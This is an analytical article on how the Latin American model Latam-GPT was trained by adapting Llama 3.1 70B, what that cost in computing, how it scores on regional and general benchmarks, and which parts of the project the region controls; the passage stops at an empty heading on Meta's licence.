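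Web search can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate on cultural questions but also more likely to choose stereotyped answers.

Chatbots' answers about Chilean books have also improved a little. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reports that when CENIA's engineers first asked ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books from Chile, it listed almost only works by the poet Pablo Neruda, some of which did not exist. By 2025, answers to the same question also included Gabriela Mistral and the novelist José Donoso, but the list was still not recent, since all three writers had died by 1996.

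There is no comparable evidence of a trend for Indigenous languages. Researchers have donated test sets in Quechua, Aymara, Guaraní and Náhuatl to La Leaderboard, a public ranking of models for Spanish and related languages, but as of February 2025 Grandury and colleagues had not run any models on them.

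## How was the model trained?

The Latam-GPT team continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on mostly regional text, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The regional stage accounts for about 2 per cent of the computation used to produce the final weights, and Meta did nearly all the rest. The team also planned a third stage to teach the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, but the released version does not seem to have gone through it.

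### Gathering the text

Much of the text the team wanted was not on the open web. Florez names universities, national libraries and congresses as sources, and points out that web crawlers have never copied many of their collections. In 2025, Florez presented the project to the science and technology commission of Peru's Congress to gather data from its institutions. According to Soto and colleagues, by the second half of that year the team had signed some agreements and was pursuing 40 more, 16 of which had reached contract review.

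The team wanted permission partly because the law is unclear. Patricia Díaz, the lawyer who heads Datysoc, told Soto and colleagues that copyright rules in the region leave much uncertainty, with Cuba's law one of the few exceptions. Signed agreements and openly licensed text avoid the problem.

Soto and colleagues contrast this approach with mass copying from the web, but judging by their own figures, the project probably did both. García counted about 200 billion tokens from partners, and 4.5 trillion once web and "collaborative" data were included. At four characters per token, the partners' text comes to about 800 gigabytes, close to the 900 gigabytes the team says it obtained from them. Florez describes a single pass over 300 billion tokens, so even if the team used all the partner text García counted, about a third of the training text must have come from elsewhere. Araujo describes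 the whole corpus as permissioned, which is probably an overstatement unless partners delivered much more text before the final run.

The corpus is mostly in Spanish, Portuguese and English. The team also planned to include the programming language Python because Soto believes that models reason better after training on languages with a logical structure. Brookings describes the corpus as "spanning over 1,500 languages". This is hard to reconcile with the LatamGPT Team's model card, which lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages.

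### Cleaning and ranking it

The team removed or altered personal data in the raw text from archives and websites so that readers could not identify individuals. It also filtered out offensive material and duplicates. Duplicates waste computing time and make a model more likely to reproduce passages word for word. The team then labelled the documents by country and by topic, such as mythology, gastronomy, economics and medicine.

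For judging quality at this scale, the team built a small model of its own, which Florez and the LatamGPT Team (2025) describe in *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*. Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a language model. If the model gave the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. Boilerplate such as cookie notices tends to score very low because its wording is predictable, while a badly scanned page full of broken words scores very high.

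Calculating perplexity normally means running a full language model over every document. To reduce that work, the team trained Wayra, a model with only 55 million parameters, to imitate the scores of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model about 18 times larger. Wayra covers Spanish, Portuguese and English and reads at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly one page of a book.

The published speeds for Wayra contradict each other. The team claims over 50,000 samples a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, but also says that 100,000 samples take about two hours, which is about 14 a second. Most of the figures are consistent if "100,000" should be 100 million, which would make the speed about 14,000 a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 20 hours to score a page from each of the billion documents that Data Observatory processed, compared with 58 days at the speed the team gives for the larger Llama model.

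Filtering by perplexity is especially risky for this project. A US model trained on little Paraguayan slang will assign it high perplexity, so a strict cut-off could remove the text that the team went door to door to collect. The team seems to have been aware of this, since the full title of its software describes perplexity as a measure of "data novelty", which is a reason to keep a document. Florez's slides mention using perplexity to order the training text by difficulty, a technique called curriculum learning. The team also recommends Wayra for discarding low-quality text, but has not published the thresholds it used for Latam-GPT.

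### Rare names and synthetic text

A large collection of text can mention Lima millions of times and still contain almost nothing about a small town in the Andes. Florez explains this with Zipf's law, the observation that a few words account for most of the text in any language, while most words are rare. The hundredth most common word appears roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. Many Latin American names and dialect words are rare in a general web crawl, so a model trained on one gets few chances to learn them.

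The team collected text on neglected subjects and generated some synthetic text (text written by a language model), because adding more web text would not change the proportions. For example, a program could turn one article about a regional festival into several explanations and questions, so that the same rare names appear more often in the training data.

How well synthetic text works depends on its source. A model given a reliable local document can restate facts that it did not learn in training. Without such a document, a foreign model can only repeat what it learned about the region in training, including any mistakes. The team has not said which method it used, which model wrote the text or how much of the corpus is synthetic, all of which matter for the claim that Latam-GPT learned from the region's own sources.

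### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining repeats a model's original training with new text, starting from finished weights instead of random numbers. After each passage, the program changes its weights so that it would have given the actual next tokens a little more probability. For each weight, the change is approximately

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how a small change in a weight would affect the prediction error. The learning rate sets how far the weight moves.

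Florez divides the regional training into two phases. The first used a "general blend" of about 240 billion tokens, and the second used about 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including questions and answers. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve and reached zero at the end. Saving the best text for the second phase makes sense because little training follows that could overwrite what the model learns from it. Questions and answers also show the model how to retrieve a fact when asked, which ordinary articles rarely do.

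The LatamGPT Team's figure of 297 billion tokens matches the sum of the two phases. Neither source breaks the phases down by language, country or type of text, so readers cannot tell how much of the training data covered Ecuadorian history, for example.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The same weights that encode Peruvian history also help the model do arithmetic and write English. Training on new text changes those weights, which can make the model worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

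Florez reports that this happened to Latam-GPT in a training run, when its accuracy on MMLU fell from 73 to 63 per cent. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge, with four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Florez presents the drop as an example of what can go wrong, so it may come from an early experiment rather than the run that produced version 1.0. The released model has also lost some general ability, according to Araujo's tests.

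The team tried two remedies. One was a lower learning rate. With the same gradient, a rate of 10⁻⁴ changes a weight a hundred times as much as a rate of 10⁻⁶. A higher rate lets the model learn more from each regional document but also damages more of its existing abilities. If the rate is too low, the model keeps those abilities but learns almost nothing new. For comparison, Florez gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ as the starting rate in Llama's original training, when the model had no earlier abilities to preserve.

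The other remedy, which Florez calls "STEM memory replay", was to mix text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics into the regional material. A weight change that improved the model's Spanish but harmed its algebra would then raise the error on the algebra passages, and training would counteract it.

Florez compares runs at learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but labels only the two with lower rates as using replay. If the first run used no replay, the comparison cannot show how much the lower rates and replay each helped. Florez's plan for the whole schedule also includes even lower rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. The technical report that the team has promised should include the final settings.

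Other teams' experience suggests replay was a sensible choice. *Continued Pretraining*, a guide from the US chip company AMD, describes training Llama-sized models on 50 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them Finnish, with no mathematics in the data. The 8-billion-parameter model became substantially worse at mathematics. The guide also reports that larger models generally lose less of their existing ability when they learn new material, which should have helped Latam-GPT.

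A closer comparison is Llama 3.3 Swallow, a Japanese model that the Institute of Science Tokyo made by further training a Llama model of the same size. *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow*, by Fujii, Miyamato and colleagues, lists about 314 billion tokens of training text, almost the same amount as for Latam-GPT. About 58 billion (18 per cent) were code and mathematics, and another 39 billion were English. According to the project's page, *Swallow LLM*, the model's score fell by only 0.8 points in arithmetic but by 14.0 in programming, even though code was the largest part of the material meant to preserve old skills. In an earlier attempt, which used code selected from a public collection, the programming score fell by over 20 points. The team reduced the loss by having a language model rewrite the code examples.

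Swallow's results suggest that replay data has to be good as well as plentiful, and that replay protects some abilities much better than others. They also make inexperience a less likely explanation for Latam-GPT's ten-point loss, because Swallow's experienced team used a similar number of tokens and its model lost more than that in one area, though on a different test.

### Teaching it to answer

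After continued pretraining, a model may respond to a question with more questions, as if extending the list on an exam. Supervised fine-tuning makes an answer the most likely continuation.

The LatamGPT Team says its fine-tuning examples cover instructions, conversation and language tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and English, but it has not said how many there are. For comparison, Fujii and colleagues used about 761,000 examples, half of them for programming.

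Latam-GPT needed this stage more than Swallow did, because Fujii and colleagues started from a version of Llama that Meta had already taught to follow instructions, while the Latam-GPT team started from the plain version. The team could therefore shape how the model responded from the beginning, but it did not inherit Meta's work on helpfulness and safety. According to Meta's description in *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a Microsoft catalogue page, Meta's tuned versions went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers guide further training.

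Fine-tuning also has to teach the model when to end its answer. A 2026 discussion on Hugging Face was about a bug in which Latam-GPT, used through an online service, repeated the word "assistant" in a loop. The service's settings may have caused the bug rather than the training, since the LatamGPT Team warns that changing the conversation format can keep answers from ending properly.

The planned third stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has judged better. For each pair, training tries to reduce

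loss = −ln σ(β × (G_better − G_worse))

G is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since the stage began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls when G increases more for the better answer than for the worse one. Training on these comparisons can teach preferences that are hard to convey through single examples, such as favoring a short honest answer over a long evasive one.

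Florez lists DPO as the last of three training stages, and a December 2025 presentation by the Latam-GPT project shows that it had a working group for alignment and evaluation. But the LatamGPT Team's model card describes only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In July 2026, the project's Hugging Face page offered only two models, this model and Wayra. The team may have tried DPO privately, but it had not released a model trained that way.

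### How much computing did it take?

Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a simple rule, which Watanabe (2025) gives in *Building Foundation Models on AWS*:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. For Latam-GPT's regional stage, the sum is

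6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²³ operations

Florez gets the same result, 126 million petaFLOPs, where one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as the regional stage used. Since the number of parameters is the same, Meta's training also took about 50 times as much computation, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The regional stage therefore accounts for about 2 per cent of the total computation.

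More than 2 per cent of the model's behaviour may be Latin American, because the most recent training can affect a model out of proportion to the amount of training involved. A ten-point fall on MMLU shows how much a run of this kind can change a model. If Meta had not published Llama, though, the team would have had to pay for the other 98 per cent of the work.

Doing this much arithmetic takes many chips working together. According to Watanabe, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 1.2 terabytes of memory. That would need at least nine of the Nvidia H200 chips the team used, and the servers Florez describes have eight each. Chips in the same server can exchange 900 gigabytes a second, but the connection between servers carries only 50 to 100. Chips that share a layer of the model have to combine their results at every layer, so the team split each layer among the eight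 chips of a single server. It divided the text and the rest of the data held in memory among different servers, which need to communicate less often.

Florez estimates that the regional stage takes six days on 128 H200s, which is almost certainly too short. Each chip would have to do about 1,900 trillion operations a second without a pause, but its peak for ordinary 16-bit calculations is about 989 trillion. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion, but that applies to 8-bit numbers or to calculations that skip many zeros. Florez probably used that figure, which gives 5.8 days.

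Real training runs do not reach the peak either, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. A common assumption is that they manage 40 per cent of it, which gives

1.26 × 10²³ ÷ (128 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Two real training runs provide a check. Fujii and colleagues trained Swallow in 16 days and 6 hours on 256 H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as H200s. The chips ran at an average of 37 per cent of that peak. Watanabe reports that Llama 3 70B, the previous version of Latam-GPT's base model, took 6.4 million chip-hours, which implies about 28 per cent of peak speed if it was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. For each speed, the table divides Florez's cost of $360,000 by the chip-hours needed to process Latam-GPT's 300 billion tokens, which gives a cost per chip-hour.

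| Assumed speed | Days on 128 chips | Chip-hours | Implied price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florez's estimate | 6 | 18,400 | $19.50 |
| 40% of peak | 29 | 88,500 | $4.07 |
| As fast as Swallow | 31 | 95,400 | $3.77 |
| As fast as Llama 3 70B | 42 | 128,000 | $2.81 |

About $4 an hour is a believable price for renting an H200, but almost $20 is not, so the $360,000 figure looks right and the six-day figure looks wrong. These are calculations, and the team does not appear to have published how long the run took. The run may also have used more chips. Florez mentions both 128 and 256, and *Omar U. Florez*, a talk announcement from the Peruvian university UCSP, refers to a cluster of 256. With 256 chips, the run would have taken about 16 days at Swallow's speed.

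The total also excludes the computing time used to test learning rates and replay mixes, clean the text, generate synthetic data and fine-tune the model.

### Why adapt a model instead of starting afresh?

Cost was the obvious reason not to train from scratch. Florez estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model that way on 2 trillion tokens would have cost $1.2 million, more than twice the launch budget of $550,000. That estimate is probably too low. Training on 2 trillion tokens takes 6.7 times as much computation as training on the regional stage's 300 billion, so at that stage's price it would have cost $2.4 million.

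Even then, the model would probably have been weaker than Llama, which was trained on more than seven times as much text. Training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did, would have cost about $18 million at the same price, not counting any failed runs.

There was also too little regional text to train a model from scratch. A rule of thumb from research on the Chinchilla model is that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter to use computing power efficiently. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. The partners' 200 billion would have covered a seventh of this, and the team would have had to take most of the rest from the web. The model would have been Latin American in that the team chose all of its text, but most of that text would have come from the same kind of source that Meta used.

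The team adapted Llama, which already wrote fluent Spanish and Portuguese, so it could spend its small budget on what the model lacked. This meant accepting Meta's licence and a base model whose knowledge stops in December 2023. Regional documents from after that date can cover some later events, but only where a partner or a website supplied them.

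## How well does Latam-GPT perform?

Latam-GPT is slightly more accurate than Meta's instruction-following version of Llama on questions about Latin America, but clearly worse at mathematics and general academic questions. Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model less than half the size of Latam-GPT, beats it in both of those areas and on one of the project's own two tests of regional knowledge.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from one researcher. The LatamGPT Team released the weights without any test scores and promised to describe its evaluation methods in a technical report. Araujo was still waiting for that report in June 2026, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since.

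### Araujo's tests

Vladimir Araujo ran the tests independently and described them in two posts. Araujo has ties to the project, having co-written a 2021 paper with Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, and says in the first post that some of the people behind the model are acquaintances, but both posts are fairly critical.

Araujo compared Latam-GPT with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Araujo's first post mislabeled the Llama model as the untuned version that the Latam-GPT team started from. The second corrected the label and left the scores unchanged.

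The general tests were all in Spanish. MMLU-ProX is a harder, translated successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question instead of four. MGSM has school math problems, EQ-Bench tests how well a model judges people's emotions, and HeadQA comes from Spanish exams for health professionals.

| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
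| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | set aside | 52.0 |

Gemma scored about 21 on HeadQA in three runs, which is worse than guessing. Araujo attributed the score to a fault in the test set-up and disregarded it. Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on the same test is about 21 questions out of 2,742, which could easily be chance. The ten-point gap in mathematics is only 25 problems, but it would rarely arise by chance.

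Gemma and Qwen would probably do even better in normal use, because Araujo ran them with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Both are about two years newer than Llama 3.1, so their lead partly reflects general progress in the field.

### Did the regional training cause the drop?

In the first post, Araujo blamed Latam-GPT's losses on catastrophic forgetting during the regional training. In the second, Araujo treats this as a hypothesis, though still the most likely one. Araujo argues that tuning a model to follow instructions usually raises such scores a little. For example, Meta's tuning took Llama from 79.3 to 83.6 on MMLU. Latam-GPT's tuning should have helped too, so a 16-point deficit suggests that something went wrong earlier, during the regional training.

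Meta's tuning may have been much better than Latam-GPT's, which would weaken this argument. On MMLU-Pro, the English test behind MMLU-ProX, Meta's published scores for Llama 3.1 70B are about 54 before tuning and 66 after. If tuning adds as many points in Spanish, the untuned Llama would score about 49. Latam-GPT's loss from regional training would then be about 3 points, plus whatever its own tuning had added.

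A Dutch project ran into a similar problem. In *ChocoLlama* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 further on Dutch text and then tuned it. Their model beat Meta's tuned version on standard tests but lost on their own test, which they considered more reliable. They suspected that Meta's tuning explained the loss, and concluded that further training on Dutch text does little for a model that already handles many languages well.

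Some forgetting is still likely, because the team saw it in its own experiments. Florez reported a ten-point fall on MMLU, presumably measured by testing the model before and after regional training. If so, Meta's tuning did not contribute to the fall. To separate the causes, outsiders would need the weights from the end of continued pretraining, before fine-tuning, which the team has not released.

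Florez's slides also list "9%-16% Avg. Accuracy" on tasks like MMLU among the features of continued pretraining. This figure probably describes gains that other teams have made with the technique, because as a claim about Latam-GPT it would contradict both Araujo's results and the ten-point drop that Florez reports.

### CHOCLO

The general tests help show whether Latam-GPT lost any general abilities, while CHOCLO, named after a South American word for corn on the cob, tests the knowledge of Latin America it was meant to gain. The Latam-GPT team generated CHOCLO's questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entries, such as a dish and its country of origin. The questions cover food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures. Florez gives the total as 200,000, but Araujo's run used 104,847.

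Each model answers in its own words. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini then checks whether each answer means the same as the reference answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that match. Guessing adds almost nothing to the score, so scores are much lower than on a multiple-choice test such as LatamQA.

| CHOCLO questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
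| All | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Easy | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| Intermediate | 33.9 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| Hard | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |

Araujo presents Latam-GPT's first place as justifying the effort, but most of its 8.2-point lead over Gemma comes from Llama. Meta's model was already 6.3 points ahead of Gemma without any of the project's regional text. The Latam-GPT team's work added the other 1.9 points, or about 2,000 more correct answers out of 104,847.

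The 1.9-point gain is a net figure. The model may have learned more than that from the regional text but lost other correct answers through forgetting or weaker tuning. For a developer choosing between Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 Instruct, though, the net result matters more. Latam-GPT gives about two more correct answers per hundred on regional trivia and ten fewer on school mathematics.

The gain is also smallest on the hard questions, where the project had most reason to expect a large one. The team chose its text to teach the model rare names and local facts, but Latam-GPT gained 1.3 points on hard questions and 2.7 on easy ones. After subtracting the new errors it made, Latam-GPT corrected one in 16 of Llama's errors on the easy questions, but only about one in 59 on the hard ones.

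It is unclear what "hard" means here. Each model's overall score is the plain average of its scores at the three levels, and the 104,847 questions divide evenly into three sets of 34,949, so the team probably wrote an easy, an intermediate and a hard question about each of 34,949 subjects. If so, a hard question may be a complicated one about a famous person rather than a simple one about an obscure village, and the small gain would be weaker evidence against the model.

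### Missing facts or smaller models?

Araujo says Gemma and Qwen scored low because the relevant facts "were simply never in their training data". This seems unlikely, since the facts come from Wikidata, which is public and overlaps heavily with Wikipedia. It also doesn't explain why Llama, which Meta didn't train on the project's corpus either, beat Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5.

A better explanation for most of the gap is that larger models store more facts. Llama and Latam-GPT have about 70 billion parameters, Gemma has 31 billion and Qwen 27 billion, and their CHOCLO scores fall in the same order. A smaller model's training data may include the fact that a certain stew comes from a certain province, but the model may still not store it, because training favours patterns that appear more often.

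Meta's own results show the effect of size when the training data stays the same. On TriviaQA-Wiki, a set of trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.6, the 70-billion version 89.8 and the 405-billion version 91.8, according to the model's page in Microsoft's catalogue. The last gain is small, possibly because the 70-billion version could already answer most of the questions. Scores on CHOCLO are much lower, so size has more room to help. Karmim and colleagues found a similar pattern on LatamQA, where the larger Mistral models scored 5 to 8 points higher than the smallest on questions about most of the region's big countries.

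Vocabulary tests give weaker support. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions on regional Spanish words, scored from 0 to 1. For the Dominican Republic, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 0.016 and the 31-billion version scored 0.668, but the smaller model may just have answered "no" to nearly everything. For Cuba, the old 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.523, ahead of the 31-billion Gemma at 0.480.

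Size is clearly not the only factor. Some very large models did worse on LatamQA than small ones from other companies, so the choice of training text must matter too, and Araujo may be partly right. The results by difficulty don't fully fit the size explanation either. Gemma trails Llama by only 2.3 points on the hard questions, compared with 8.7 on the easy ones, but the gap should be largest on the hard questions if Gemma lacks room for obscure facts. Another possibility is that newer models more often answer "I don't know". CHOCLO scores that answer as zero, the same as an invented one, and Araujo does not report how often each model declined to answer.

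Running the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama on CHOCLO would be a good way to decide between these explanations. If the 405-billion version scored well above 39.5, regional training would look like an expensive substitute for a bigger base model.

### Is the 1.9-point gain real?

With more than 100,000 questions, a 1.9-point gap is very unlikely to come from luck in which ones were chosen. The larger risks are the judge, the test itself, and that Araujo ran each test only once.

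A judge that makes the same mistakes with every model does little harm. If it accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of right ones, then

measured gap = (1 − a − r) × true gap

If both error rates are 5 per cent, a true gap of 2.1 points would show up as 1.9, so such errors make a real gain look smaller.

The problem is worse if the judge treats the models differently. Llama got about 62 per cent of the questions wrong, so if gpt-5.4-mini accepted just 3 in 100 more of Latam-GPT's wrong answers than of Llama's, that alone would create a gap of about 1.9 points. This could happen if one model gave short answers in the style of the reference while the other wrote paragraphs. A bias this small could explain Latam-GPT's gain over Llama, but Gemma's deficit is much too large to explain this way.

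Researchers can check a model judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers. *P3B3* (2026) includes such a check for its test of whether models write European or Brazilian Portuguese. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the model judges scored between 0.75 and 0.81 against the human ratings, while the figure for the human raters was 0.69. So a model can judge at least that question well. Araujo reports no human check of the CHOCLO grades and advises readers not to treat the absolute scores as official.

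The other concern is that the Latam-GPT team wrote the test for its own model. The topics in CHOCLO closely match those the team lists for its training corpus, such as gastronomy, flora and fauna, celebrations and important figures. The last phase of the regional training also included questions and answers. If the team generated any of these from Wikidata, the model could have been trained on questions very like the ones in the test.

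There is no evidence that the model saw the test answers during training. Its gain of only 1.9 points suggests that it didn't see many of them, since that should have raised its score by far more. Nobody outside the team can check until it publishes the corpus.

### Trueque

The team's second test, Trueque (Spanish for "barter"), is closer to what people want to know. Florez says it contains about 2,000 questions and answers from the Copuchat site, which the team cleaned and filtered. The first public version has 500 human-reviewed questions. Araujo added the test in the second post, using the same judge.

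| Model | Trueque score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 |
| Latam-GPT | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46.0 |

Gemma leads Latam-GPT by 64 questions out of 500, far too many to be due to chance. Latam-GPT leads Llama by only 13, which chance could explain. Gemma's lead also casts some doubt on Araujo's view that newer models were never trained on the region's facts. Gemma evidently contains a good deal of information about the topics Copuchat's users asked about, even if it recalls fewer of the details in Wikidata.

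Trueque is probably the better guide for someone building a product, because its questions came from people rather than a database. But it is much smaller, and Copuchat's users may have been unusually interested in AI or in testing the model's local knowledge. Araujo concludes in the second post that Latam-GPT knows the region better than any of the other three models, which is true on CHOCLO but not on Trueque.

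Gemma is also cheaper to run, because its weights take up about 62 gigabytes of memory, compared with 140 for Latam-GPT. On these results, a company that wanted a Spanish-language assistant for Latin American customers would need a specific reason to choose Latam-GPT.

The team has shown its own results in Florez's slides, which include charts for Trueque and a comparison of seven models with between 20 billion and a trillion parameters. It does not seem to have published the scores as a table with its methods. The comparison apparently used Gemma 3, the generation before the one that beat Latam-GPT in Araujo's test.

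### Known faults and missing tests

Users have publicly reported only one specific fault, the repeated "assistant" loop. A member of the project's Hugging Face group joined the discussion, but it is unclear whether anyone found the cause. It is hard to judge reliability from one bug report, because few people were using the model. In July 2026 the model's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads and 41 likes, though the download count excludes people who use the model through a hosting company.

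The LatamGPT Team warns of factual errors, outdated information, bias, and performance that varies between countries and subjects, but does not say on which countries or subjects the model performs poorly. The team also tells developers to test the model in their own field before relying on it.

Several of the project's main promises remain untested. Araujo's tests were all in Spanish, so there are no comparable results for Portuguese, the language of the region's largest country. They also did not cover prejudice against migrants or local slang in customer service, and a good score on Wikidata facts does not show that a model can understand that slang.

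Other researchers may fill some of these gaps. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes LatamBoard, a website where researchers would publish regional tests under open licences and compare systems such as DeepSeek, GPT and Latam-GPT using the same procedure. The site does not seem to have scores for the released version of Latam-GPT yet.

The project does not seem to have released a later version of the model either. Featherless lists a smaller model with a similar name, *latamgpt 1b sft* (2026), but it comes from a personal account and is not a reduced copy of Latam-GPT. Its developer tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on instructions that include Chilean conversations. According to TeleSemana, CENIA will use the Microsoft credits to maintain and extend Latam-GPT, but the October report mentions no new version. Florez lists as future work a model that also handles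 images.

Nobody appears to have published CHOCLO scores for any of the leading models of late 2026. These models would probably beat Latam-GPT. Gemma, which is much smaller than they are, already leads Latam-GPT by almost 13 points on Trueque, and if size explains most of the differences on CHOCLO, the leading models should do better there too. With web search, they could also look up many of the answers, because CHOCLO's facts come from a public database.

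## Which parts of Latam-GPT does the region control?

Latin American institutions control Latam-GPT's training text, its team and its small cash budget. US companies control the chips, the cloud and the base model. Anyone in the region can keep, run and alter version 1.0 of the finished model, but only on terms that Meta wrote.

The table applies the test of autonomy from earlier: what would stop if the party in control of each layer refused all further business?

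| Layer | Who controls it | What would stop | What the region could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and the US government | Purchases of new machines | Use chips already installed, or rent |
| Computing site | Amazon, for version 1.0 | Further training on its servers | Rent from another company, or build its own site |
| Base model | Meta | Access to newer Llama models | Keep Llama 3.1, or change base |
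| Licence | Meta | The right to use the model, for anyone who breaks the terms | Comply, or retrain on a base with freer terms |
| Training text | CENIA and its partners | New text from that partner | Find other sources |
| Staff | The specialists and their employers | Work that only they know how to do | Pay them better, and document the work |
| Money | CENIA and CAF | New versions | Find other funders |
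| Hosting | Microsoft | The project's own running copy | Move the files to another host |

### Chips and Amazon's cloud

The team trained version 1.0 on Nvidia H200 chips in Amazon's cloud, so Amazon owns the hardware wherever it is located. Florez calls it the first foundation model trained in Latin America. That may be accurate, since Amazon has a data centre in São Paulo, but the project does not seem to have named the one it used.

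Amazon could refuse the next training run or charge more for it, but it does not control the finished weights, because the team has copied those files elsewhere. Several other cloud companies rent out the same chips. Moving the eight terabytes of collected text to one of them would take about 18 hours over a one-gigabit connection, and the team would need to do some engineering work to adapt the software.

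Chips are harder to replace, because no Latin American company makes anything comparable to Nvidia's H200. The US government can restrict their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including all of Latin America. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would not have stopped Latam-GPT from buying the 128 or 256 H200s it needed, because it exempted orders of up to about 1,700 of the similar H100 a year. A stricter rule could stop a project of this size from buying new chips.

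### The Tarapacá supercomputer

The supercomputer planned for later versions, at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, does not seem to be running yet. In February 2026 Euronews reported that the machine had yet to be installed, and IntelliNews that it was "being installed". Rivero wrote a few weeks later as if the centre already existed, but on 6 December 2026 the summary of a Chilean radio programme, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026), still referred to "the project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica. The summary does not mention Latam-GPT, but the programme's guest was David Laroze, a Tarapacá researcher, so it probably refers to the same centre.

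IntelliNews puts the cost at $4.5 million, Valverde at $5 million, and Rivero at $10 million. *Wired* also reports $10 million, as a projected investment, and describes 12 servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

CENIA's proposal for a smaller purchase suggests how these figures fit together. Devia Manriquez (2025), in *Foundational Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (FAIRR)*, asked Chile's national research agency to help buy three servers with eight H200s each for a site in Santiago. The price was 815 million pesos before tax, or about $870,000 at the time. At that price, twelve servers would cost about $3.5 million. The lower figures are therefore plausible for the machine with its network and storage, and the $10 million figure is plausible for the whole centre, including its building, power and cooling.

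At the speed of the Japanese Swallow run, 96 H200 GPUs could repeat Latam-GPT's regional training in about 41 days. The proposed Santiago machine would have 24 and need five and a half months. That is about half of the 7,776 hours of machine time a year that Devia Manriquez planned for all users. It is unclear whether the agency approved the purchase.

Either machine would let CENIA train adapted models without going through a cloud company, but CENIA would still need a base model, because repeating Meta's original training on 96 chips would take nearly six years. A third Chilean project, SCAI-Lab, has $7 million for its first stage and 65 participating institutions, according to the University of Chile's *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI*.

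### Microsoft and the running model

CENIA was already running Latam-GPT on Azure when it announced a two-year memorandum of understanding with Microsoft in October 2026. The $250,000 in credits, which last until February 2027, are cloud capacity, not cash, as TeleSemana points out.

The credits are generous for hosting but modest for training. At about $4 per chip-hour, the price implied by Florez's training costs, they would keep 21 H200s running for the four months between the announcement and the end of February. One full-precision copy of Latam-GPT needs two H200s. The same credits would pay for only about 70 per cent of another regional training run.

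Microsoft can also influence the project's direction. Its AI for Good Lab will give "direct guidance" on CENIA's technical plan and take part in research with the project's universities, according to TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026). The two organisations will also develop case studies in education, public services and health. No reported term of the memorandum gives Microsoft a veto, but a project with a $550,000 launch budget may find it hard to reject advice from a company that pays for its servers.

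If Microsoft withdrew, CENIA could move the weights to another host within a day. Featherless already offers the model in a compressed form that uses one byte per parameter instead of two. At that size the weights take up about 70 gigabytes, so a university with a single H200 could run a copy for a few users.

A government with confidential data would have a good reason to run its own copy. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets US authorities order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. That applies to anything an Argentine or Peruvian ministry sends to a model on Azure, even if the server is in South America.

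### Meta's licence

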